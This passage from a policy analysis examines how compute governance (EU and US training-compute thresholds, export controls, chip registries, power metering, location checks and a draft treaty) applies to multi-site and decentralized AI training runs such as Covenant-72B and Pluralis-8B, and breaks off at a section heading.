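Compute governance means using chips and computing power to monitor or regulate AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) start from how chips differ from the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a public algorithm, dataset or finished model almost for free, but a chip is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one person is using its full capacity.

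The argument that compute is governable rests on four properties. Large training runs are detectable, because they take thousands of specialized chips and as much electricity as a town. Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Only a few companies design advanced chips, manufacture them or build the machines that make them, so a government can regulate the whole industry at a few points.

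Multi-site training barely weakens these properties, because each site is still a large industrial building and one company owns all the chips. Decentralized training weakens them more. It mostly affects detectability, because a participant may have only eight GPUs or a single gaming card. Excludability becomes partial, since each owner can disconnect their own machine but nobody else's. The total compute is also harder to measure when nobody has a full list of the machines. All the chips still come from the same few manufacturers.

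Sastry and colleagues anticipated some of this, although in February 2024 they described massively decentralized training as "currently technically infeasible". The training of Pluralis-8B has since shown that it can work at small scale. Sastry and colleagues also recommended excluding consumer hardware from oversight. By their estimate, datacenter AI chips were less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022, so a government can monitor them without affecting most people's computers. If gaming cards could be used to train dangerous models, the government would have to accept a gap in its oversight or start monitoring private machines.

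### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test yet. The European Commission considers training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, but the most suitable one at present.

The EU's AI Act has two training-compute thresholds, and the higher one, $10^{25}$ FLOP, is in the Act itself. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate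 a model trained with less compute if its abilities or impact are comparable.

The lower threshold, $10^{23}$ FLOP, comes from the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines. A text-generating model trained with more compute than that normally counts as "general-purpose". Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duty, but not from the other two.

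These rules have applied since August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule on August 2, 2026, although amendments that year postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

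The American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses $10^{26}$ and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same approach.

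The table compares several runs with these lines.

| Run | FLOP | EU general-purpose line ($10^{23}$) | EU systemic-risk line ($10^{25}$) | California and New York ($10^{26}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | $2.6\times10^{22}$ | 26% | 0.26% | 0.026% |
| INTELLECT-1 | $6.0\times10^{22}$ | 60% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience 40B | $2.9\times10^{23}$ | 2.9 times | 2.9% | 0.29% |
| Covenant-72B | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | 4.8 times | 4.8% | 0.48% |
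| Marin 535B-A23B | $2.5\times10^{24}$ | 25 times | 25% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | $5\times10^{26}$ | 5,000 times | 50 times | 5 times |

Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the compute that triggers the EU's systemic-risk duties, but nearly five times the amount the EU uses to identify a general-purpose model. The model therefore probably falls under the EU's basic duties if it is on the European market and someone counts as its provider.

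If decentralized runs keep growing 5.3-fold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, one will cross the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in early 2028 and $10^{26}$ in mid-2029. That trend is uncertain, but the EU's threshold is close enough that how to oversee such runs could become a practical question within a few years.

### How a dispersed run counts toward a threshold

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that combines models by averaging their parameters must add up the compute used to train all of them. If four groups each use $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train a copy and then average the copies, the resulting model counts as having used $1.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though no group exceeded it alone.

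The computing a model uses to generate data for its own training normally counts too, including for discarded samples, unless the data are public. In a run like INTELLECT-2, where generating attempts at tasks took most of the computing, contributors' machines could account for most of the total computing used for reinforcement learning.

The guidelines don't mention updates that participants submit and a validator rejects. Covenant-72B's validator left out about 30% of the updates it received, and counting the compute spent on them would raise the total from $4.8\times10^{23}$ to about $6.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP. This wouldn't change Covenant-72B's legal position, but counting such updates could move a run from just below a threshold to above it.

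Measurement could also be a problem. Lidin and colleagues' token estimate for the first Gauntlet run could be off by a third either way, slightly more than the 30% error the Commission allows. A run that records how many tokens each participant processes could produce a more accurate estimate, if the participants report honestly.

The duty to notify depends on someone planning the run. The Act's drafters reasoned that providers allocate computing power in advance and can therefore tell whether a model will exceed the compute threshold. This applies equally to a company training in a single datacenter and one training across several of its own sites. The organizers of an open run can choose a number of tokens, but they can't be sure who will join, as Covenant-72B's organizers found. A more popular run might grow larger than planned.

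Compute thresholds are in one way stricter for decentralized runs, because they count all operations, including those that add little to the model. With Epoch AI's rough sixfold penalty for using 10,000 nodes, a decentralized run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would produce a model about as good as a datacenter run of $1.7\times10^{24}$ FLOP, but only the decentralized model would face the systemic-risk presumption.

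### Reporting large clusters

The 2023 order also required companies to report large computing clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if it could perform more than $10^{20}$ operations per second, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and was in a single datacenter.

That is about the speed of 100,000 H100s. Running at 30% of its peak speed, such a cluster could perform $10^{26}$ operations in 39 days. The government would therefore have known where someone could train a frontier model before anyone did so. The duty ended with the rest of the order.

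The single-datacenter condition was a poor fit for multi-site training because two linked sites, each slightly below the limit, could have formed a cluster well above it without either being reportable. This would have mattered less at the largest scale. In Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt network, even a 300-megawatt site with its proportional share of the chips would be nearly six times over the limit. A future rule could close the gap by adding up all the linked sites that one company controls.

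That wouldn't work for a decentralized run, where no single company controls the sites. Lowering the speed limit wouldn't help much either. Even by Epoch AI's high estimate, Covenant-72B's whole network ran at less than 1% of $10^{20}$ operations per second, and a single participant needed only eight chips. A limit low enough to include such participants would also cover many university laboratories and small companies.

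### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many AI developers rent their chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. These companies could check who their customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The 2023 order called for reports on foreign customers who used enough computing power to train a model above the order's threshold on a reportable cluster. A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have required checks on any customer who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

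A threshold as high as $10^{26}$ operations spares ordinary customers. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. This understates the cost, because their worked example is GPT-4, which they estimate took $2\times10^{25}$ operations. Under the same assumptions (H100s running at 30% of peak speed and rented at $5.60 an hour), $10^{26}$ operations would have cost about $520 million.

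Such a check is limited because each provider sees only its own customers. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one run into smaller jobs at different cloud providers so that none of them attracts attention. In banking, structuring means splitting up deposits to stay below a reporting limit. DiLoCo and similar methods make compute structuring more feasible because the jobs need to exchange data only occasionally.

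Compute structuring is usually a hidden form of multi-site training, since one party still directs all the work. The total compute is the same, so the developer's obligations under a compute threshold don't change, but a violation is harder to notice. Providers would have to share information to see that their customers' jobs are parts of the same training run. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks was moving too slowly to deal with the risk, though they were unsure how likely anyone was to try compute structuring.

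A decentralized run can stay below the level without any intent to deceive. A participant in Covenant-72B who rented eight B200s at $50 an hour for all 81 days would have spent about $97,000 and contributed about $3\times10^{22}$ FLOP of the accepted work, roughly 1/3,500 of $10^{26}$. A volunteer who uses a gaming card at home has no cloud provider to run a check.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It updated the rules in October 2023 and several times since. These controls limit how many good chips the country's developers can get, and they don't depend on anyone noticing a training run. However, smuggling and renting chips abroad weaken them.

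Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain effective. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but training a model still takes as many operations as before, and often more. Large companies can also adopt any method that decentralized projects invent. Kryś and colleagues add that very fast memory makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which favors buyers with a lot of money.

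The figures from actual runs support them. The American controls largely exempted gaming cards, so a restricted developer might try to pool those instead. But to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in 100 days, a network would have to be about 1,300 times as fast as the one that trained Pluralis-8B. Consumer hardware is therefore a gap in the controls, but so far it offers little help to a developer trying to reach the frontier.

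Dispersed training makes finished models harder to contain. Every Covenant-72B participant had to hold the whole model to train it, so someone with eight chips could end up with a model that took more than a hundred to train, wherever the other chips were. Openly releasing the weights of a centrally trained model would have the same effect.

Dispersed training would weaken one proposed refinement of export controls much more. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that could exchange data quickly only with a small, approved group of other chips. A government could then permit more exports, because buyers couldn't join the chips into a large cluster. No such chips existed when they wrote. The idea relies on slow connections making large-scale training impractical, but DiLoCo and SparseLoCo were designed to overcome that obstacle. If each approved group were large enough to hold the model, it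 could train as one node and exchange updates with other groups every half hour. The size of the group would then matter more than the speed of its outside connection. Kryś and colleagues suggest that controls could instead focus on networking within a node and on memory speed, since low-communication methods still need both.

### Does dispersal make thresholds useless?

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written for Hyperdimensional shortly after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that compute thresholds would not last. He reasoned that as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Legislators can raise the threshold to spare those companies, but developers also learn to do more with less compute, so a higher threshold lets capable models through. He cites models with 8 billion parameters that matched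 the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks after 18 months.

Training across several sites can also undermine a customer check that starts at a published level, because publishing the level gives anyone who wants to avoid the check "precise instructions" for doing so. Ball didn't expect leading American companies to hide their runs this way, but he worried about other actors. He thought thresholds were reasonable as a temporary way to identify the few largest developers.

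Ball also listed several unknowns, including whether a run could combine datacenters owned by different companies or mix different kinds of chip. The Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B runs have since done these things, but with less than a hundredth of SB 1047's compute threshold. So Ball was right about the direction of the technology, but no one has reported a large hidden run like the one he imagined.

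Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* makes the opposite case, drawing on the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They estimate that only about a dozen companies own enough datacenters for a frontier training run, even one spread over several sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already record how much compute their large customers use. The article also argues that linking secret sites would take so much optical fiber that the construction would reveal them.

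The ownership argument is stronger than the one about fiber. A developer that exchanges full gradients after every step needs very high-capacity cables, as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. But in Charles and colleagues' simulations, DiLoCo needed less than 2 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time, and many buildings already have connections that fast. The developer would still need the chips, which are much harder to get unnoticed than an internet connection.

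Both articles mainly use "decentralized" to mean training across several datacenters. A list of a dozen companies would not include the participants in a permissionless run, so Heim and Pilz's point offers less reassurance about such runs. For now, the reassurance is that these runs are small. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning needs less communication and might be easier to disperse. INTELLECT-2 showed that dispersed reinforcement learning works in practice.

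### Better algorithms put more pressure on thresholds

Ball's dilemma would exist even if every model were trained in a single building, and evidence from 2026 has made it more serious. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. So a developer could train some of the world's most capable models in ordinary datacenters without crossing California's compute threshold.

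According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of $10^{25}$ since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

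*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Some of these proposals assume that better algorithms can safely become public as long as inspectors watch every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute, inspectors would have many more clusters to watch. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more than $10^{26}$.

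Better algorithms and decentralized training make each other more important. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. A model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would take $10^{25}$ in about two years, and a run the size of Covenant-72B could match it in just under five. If decentralized runs also kept growing 5.3-fold a year, the wait would be

$$t = \frac{\ln(10^{26}/4.8\times10^{23})}{\ln(3\times5.3)} \approx 1.9\ \text{years}.$$

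The run that got there would use about $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. That is just above the EU's systemic-risk line and about an eighth of California's.

This is probably too fast, because the calculation assumes that decentralized runs use compute as efficiently as datacenters and benefit equally from new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small runs and become valuable only in large ones. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret. And by the time a decentralized run matched today's frontier models, the leading companies would have better ones.

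*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, distinguishes a model's capabilities relative to other models from its absolute capabilities. As long as more compute produces better models, a few large developers will probably build the best ones, and governments can still oversee those developers through their chips. But a model may be dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a pathogen. The compute needed to reach that level keeps falling, so more groups will be able to assemble it.

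The Commission can respond by changing the EU threshold or adding capability tests to it. Kaplan discusses another measure, the loss a model reaches in pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would apply to an efficient model however little compute it took to train, but pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Gauntlet's validator already measures loss during a run, so the organizers of an open run could calculate how close they were to the limit. They would still need a way to make participants stop there.

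## Can a dispersed training run be found?

A compute threshold or a limit on loss works only if someone knows that a run is happening. Most large runs are easy to find, because volunteer projects advertise for participants and the biggest companies build datacenters that show up in satellite images. For these runs, governments need reporting rules more than they need ways to detect them. A dispersed run is harder to find if its organizers want to keep it secret. Nobody has publicly identified such a run near frontier scale, so the evidence on finding them comes from simulations, searches for ordinary datacenters and the enforcement of export controls.

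### Runs that announce themselves

Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain, and its organizers published the number of parameters and training tokens. A regulator could have calculated the training compute from these figures without contacting anyone. Learning who supplied the chips would have been harder, since even the organizers could only estimate how many participants they had. A law could require organizers to record who contributes. This would be a small change for a project like Pluralis-8B, whose Authorizer already checks every node before it joins.

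### Sites that inspectors already know

When a company trains across its own datacenters, inspectors know where to look but may not know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence even if the others fail. Three monitor hardware through security features built into the chips, taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

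The hardware layers are mostly unbuilt. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of existing chips, and millions of insecure AI chips might need replacing. Engineers could add taps and sensors to existing datacenters, but the strongest taps would require new networking hardware, and precise coverage could require a sensor for every chip.

Power metering is the best-tested way to detect training. Chips that train a model together are synchronized, so a facility's power use rises and falls with each training step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm even as its pace drifts. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations where the operator claimed to be running only finished models and made no effort to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training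 runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

The team also simulated eight ways to hide training. Only one worked, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small-scale training, hiding this way also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

The chips within each site of a multi-site run still train in step, so a power meter there should pick up the same rhythm. The meter wouldn't show which other sites were working on the same model. It is also unclear how much computing an operator could hide from power sensors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats this as an open question and derives a cautious upper limit. Inspectors would also need to have found the building and installed a meter in it.

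### Searching for undeclared sites

Governments can use more than satellites to search for a hidden run. Spreading a run over more sites leaves less to see at each one, but it usually involves more staff, more purchases and more places to inspect.

| Method | What it observes | Chips already sold? | Effect of more sites | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large cooling equipment | Yes | Much weaker | Tests on real facilities |
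| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Yes | Much weaker | Estimates |
| Internet traffic | Repeated exchanges between sites | Yes | More to see, but through more companies | Preliminary research |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip, and where | Only if someone declares or traces them | Little change | Partial tracing from public sources |
| Signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Some recent models | Little change | A prototype and an Nvidia tool |
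| Purchase and rental records | Who acquires computing power | Yes, if records exist | More transactions, each smaller | In use for export controls |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | Yes | More possible informants | In use in other fields |
| Short-notice inspections | The chips themselves | Yes | More visits, but also more leads | In use for nuclear treaties |

Satellite surveillance needs no cooperation from the country being watched. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a facility has to be before each search method fails. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, and the cooling equipment they need looks out of place for the size of the building. The paper cites an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of those below. The sample had only four facilities below 10 megawatts, so it is weak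 evidence about small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But small datacenters use the same kinds of cooling as hotels and supermarkets, so sharper images wouldn't help tell them apart by their cooling.

The number of buildings to check also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use put the number of datacenters worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and at 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Searching electricity records has a similar weakness and requires help from utilities. Even a steady 10-megawatt load could belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A home or office with eight chips, the minimum for joining Covenant-72B, would not stand out among millions of ordinary customers.

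Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can still find most facilities with 10,000 or more H100s, unless the owner is deliberately hiding them. They say nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Dispersing a training run makes it more visible in internet traffic. In an ordinary datacenter, the nodes exchange gradients over an internal network that outsiders can't see, but a dispersed run has to send its updates through outside companies. Kryś and colleagues think the volume and addresses of this traffic could reveal a run split between several cloud providers, but only if those providers share information. They describe work on detecting such runs as preliminary. Low-communication methods weaken the signal by reducing traffic. A Covenant-72B participant uploaded only about 13 megabits per second on average.

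*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. This is a reasonable worry about detection through satellites and power records, but it depends on continued scaling, and the largest decentralized runs have recently grown no faster than the frontier. Chips also leave traces before they are used.

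### Keeping a register of chips

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, starting at the factory. A registry is practical for new AI chips because few companies make them. A government that tracked every new chip would only have to search for those sold before tracking began.

Tracing the older chips is difficult but not hopeless. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used open sources to identify the owners of about 78% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI has identified facilities that hold only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

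The number of untraced chips limits how much computing can be hidden, wherever the chips are. A million chips is a very loose limit, because if they were all H100s running at 30% of peak speed, they could perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in about four days. Most are probably in ordinary use by small companies, but a registry would have to be much more complete to rule out a hidden frontier run.

Dispersal does little to weaken a registry, because a registry counts chips instead of buildings. Baker and colleagues think tracking chips from the factory onward could work even if a run were split over relatively small clusters. They also suggest exempting people who own only a few chips, which would spare ordinary users but leave out some of the people a permissionless run recruits. A registry of AI chips would also miss gaming cards like those that trained Pluralis-8B.

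### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A registry records where a chip should be. Signal delay offers a way to check this from a distance. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the distance $d$ in kilometers satisfies

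$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t.$$

A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fiber. Real connections take indirect routes and pass through other equipment, which adds delay and makes the estimate less precise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how measurements from several servers in known locations narrow the area where the chip could be.

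*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a tool based on the same principle. The tool would be optional for customers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Some chips already sold therefore have the necessary security features, but their owners would have to install new software.

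Estimates of when the method could be ready differ. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that it would take two to four years and described its precision as relatively low. Avellar and Grunewald think that governments and companies could introduce it in about a year, and they estimate that it would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Low precision may be acceptable for export controls, where the question is usually which country a chip is in.

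Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a determined opponent could deceive the system, and that it can't locate chips in transit or storage. A more basic limitation for dispersed runs is that a chip can correctly report that it is at its approved address while being used in an undeclared training run. Location checks could make such a run harder to supply with smuggled chips, but they wouldn't reveal it.

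### Bills in the US Congress

The Chip Security Act would require location checks or similar safeguards for advanced AI chips exported from the United States. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. By mid-November it was still not law, but lawmakers were considering adding it to the annual defense authorization act, whose final text was due in December.

The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the safeguard. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include facility inspections, statements from companies and location checks based on signal delay. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's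 representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia didn't confirm his account or put anything in writing. The H100 prototype gives some support to Foster's view that tracking is feasible, at least for a rough check.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the committee's version for listing "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is practical, since advance warning gives an owner time to prepare. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. For dispersed training, the bill's larger gap is that it applies to chips sent abroad, so it would not cover a hidden run inside the United States.

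Another proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, was introduced in the Senate in 2025 and would pay people who report violations of the export controls.

### Purchases and rentals

Anyone assembling a large run has to buy or rent the chips, wherever they put them. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports a simulation in which rules based only on cluster size left a gap, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and memory thresholds. It also considers financial and procurement investigations very well suited to dispersed runs. Investigators could look for related chip purchases much as banks look for deposits split up to avoid reporting requirements.

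Such investigations need access to sellers' records. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as low in effectiveness, because people can forge documents and hide behind other companies. They rate more thorough checks on a customer's identity and ownership as moderately effective, but mainly before a sale, since they can't show what happens to the chips later.

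Rented computing leaves records too. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors could examine how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. These records could help reveal compute structuring. Avellar and Grunewald expected some cloud checks to matter only if the government extended export rules to cloud access. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that covers some remote access to computing power in foreign datacenters, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

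### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower programs need no new hardware, and governments already use them in other fields. Baker and colleagues consider them one of the few layers close to ready for use. They suggest confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has told inspectors, so that employees can report anything they know to be false. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person and could report anonymously, perhaps for a reward.

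Large projects have many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Spreading a run over more sites probably means more people maintain the machines. Baker and colleagues argue that a network of thousands of consumer devices would undermine their hardware layers but would still likely involve many accomplices who might talk.

That argument is strongest for a company whose staff know what they are working on. A technician at one small site may see nothing unusual, and a volunteer may not know how large the whole run is or whether it is legal. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that a violator could rely on a small, carefully chosen group, and that automation may reduce how many people AI development needs. They say it is unclear how effective all three layers that rely on people would be. Still, these methods don't depend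 on the size of any building, so they are more useful against a dispersed run than satellite images are.

### Inspections and random checks

Inspectors can examine chips directly, including those sold long ago, but they need legal access and a reason to visit a particular place. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, which concentrated on inspecting facilities, failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Inspectors can also be fooled at a site they visit. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that people accused of smuggling chips had staged an inspection.

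Dispersing a training run greatly increases the number of sites for inspectors to visit. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces. At that pace, visiting each of Covenant-72B's 70 or so participants once would take nearly four years. But inspectors may not need to visit them all, because Rahman points out that evidence from a single node can expose the rest of an operation. In Covenant-72B, for example, any participant's machines would have held the model and the other participants' updates.

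Random return requests would avoid most of the travel. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Commerce Department pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a fraction $f$ of the chips have gone missing and the department requests $n$ at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

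If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 requests for randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of including a missing one. The method works equally well whether the chips are supposed to be in one building or a thousand, because it samples chips rather than sites. The burden on owners would be small, since datacenters already replace about nine of every 2,000 such chips each year due to failures. But nobody has used the method for export controls, and it requires a registry that doesn't yet exist. Like signal delay, it also checks only where chips are, so it can't show what they have been computing.

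### A treaty that counts linked chips together

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these methods in a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, require approval for those above $10^{22}$, and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed would take four years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, so a single cluster below the limit would be too slow to be much use for a banned run.

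The draft deals with dispersed training in its definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, linked by fast connections, or "networked to perform workloads together". A cluster also falls under the rules if it has more memory than 16 H100s, however slow its chips are. The memory limit targets methods such as DiLoCo, in which every node holds the whole model.

Under these rules, a Covenant-72B participant with eight B200s would alone exceed the limit, since those chips are about as fast as 18 H100s. Most of Pluralis-8B's contributors had far less, but their machines together were equal to about 41 H100s and would count as one cluster. Both runs used more than $10^{22}$ FLOP and would need approval from inspectors on site at the training facility. Neither run took place at one facility that they could inspect, so the treaty would in practice end open runs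 of this size.

Even if a definition covers a dispersed run, someone still has to find it. Scher and colleagues' plan relies on intelligence agencies, supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites at another country's request. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. Small sites are hard to find, which is a good reason to doubt the technical claim too, at least for chips whose holders are already unknown.

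Their limit would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below two within two years to give the same protection, and eventually it would cover home computers. They doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Instead, they would restrict the research that makes training more efficient, which would mean monitoring researchers as well as chips.

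## Who controls a decentralized run, and who answers for it in law?

A regulator who finds a decentralized run still has to decide whom to hold responsible for it. Laws on AI models place duties on a "provider" or "developer", and they fit best when a single company trains a model and offers it to customers. In a decentralized run, one group may design the model, others may supply the chips, and someone else may publish the result.

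The four best-documented runs were more centralized than that. In each, one company chose the model and data and wrote the software that participants ran.

| Layer | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model and data | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Wrote the software | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
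| Admitted participants | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Nobody (open registration on Bittensor) | Pluralis, through the Authorizer |
| Selected updates | Nobody (every responsive node counted) | Nobody (randomly chosen nodes confirmed that updates arrived) | A validator | Nobody, but only Pluralis's nodes did the averaging |
| Stored shared files | The nodes | The nodes and Hugging Face | Cloudflare | A commercial cloud service |
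| Supplied or paid for the computing | 30 sponsors | Approved contributors | Participants, who earned Bittensor tokens | Contributors and Pluralis |
| Holds the full weights | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who downloads them | Pluralis, in saved copies |

The companies also steered the runs during training. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe changing the data four-fifths of the way through, raising the share of educational web text from 55% to 80% and halving the share of computer code. When four of 12 nodes dropped out at once, they chose to restart from a saved copy. Lidin and colleagues cut the size of Covenant-72B's shared updates by 35% late in the run, when progress had stalled. Neither team describes asking the contributors about these decisions.

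Prime Intellect's launch announcement for *INTELLECT–1* invited anyone to contribute computing power, but at first only through the company's own platform. Every node joined the same private network and sent a signal to a central record every two seconds, and the software dropped any node that sent no signal for six seconds. The technical report thanks some sponsors by company name and others only by handles such as "oldmankotaro" and "washout_segment_0b". Prime Intellect may know who these people are, but a regulator working from the published record would not.

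Software handled more of the administration in the Consilience run. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a "coordinator", a program on the Solana blockchain that keeps the list of participants, starts each phase of the run, assigns data at random and removes nodes that stop responding. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes later runs on the same system as having "no human intermediary".

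That describes the network's hour-to-hour operation reasonably well, but people at Nous made the important decisions. They chose the model's design, left some less common languages out of the data, planned to train on 20 trillion tokens and later moved on to other models. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The system was still a test network that admitted only approved machines, and Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* told interested contributors to contact the company.

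The published weights are in the Hugging Face account of another organization, the Psyche Foundation, which calls itself a nonprofit. Two of the account's listed members, Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, also co-wrote the paper on DeMo, the Nous training method. The foundation and Nous therefore seem closely connected, but they could still have different legal duties.

### The Authorizer in a "leaderless" network

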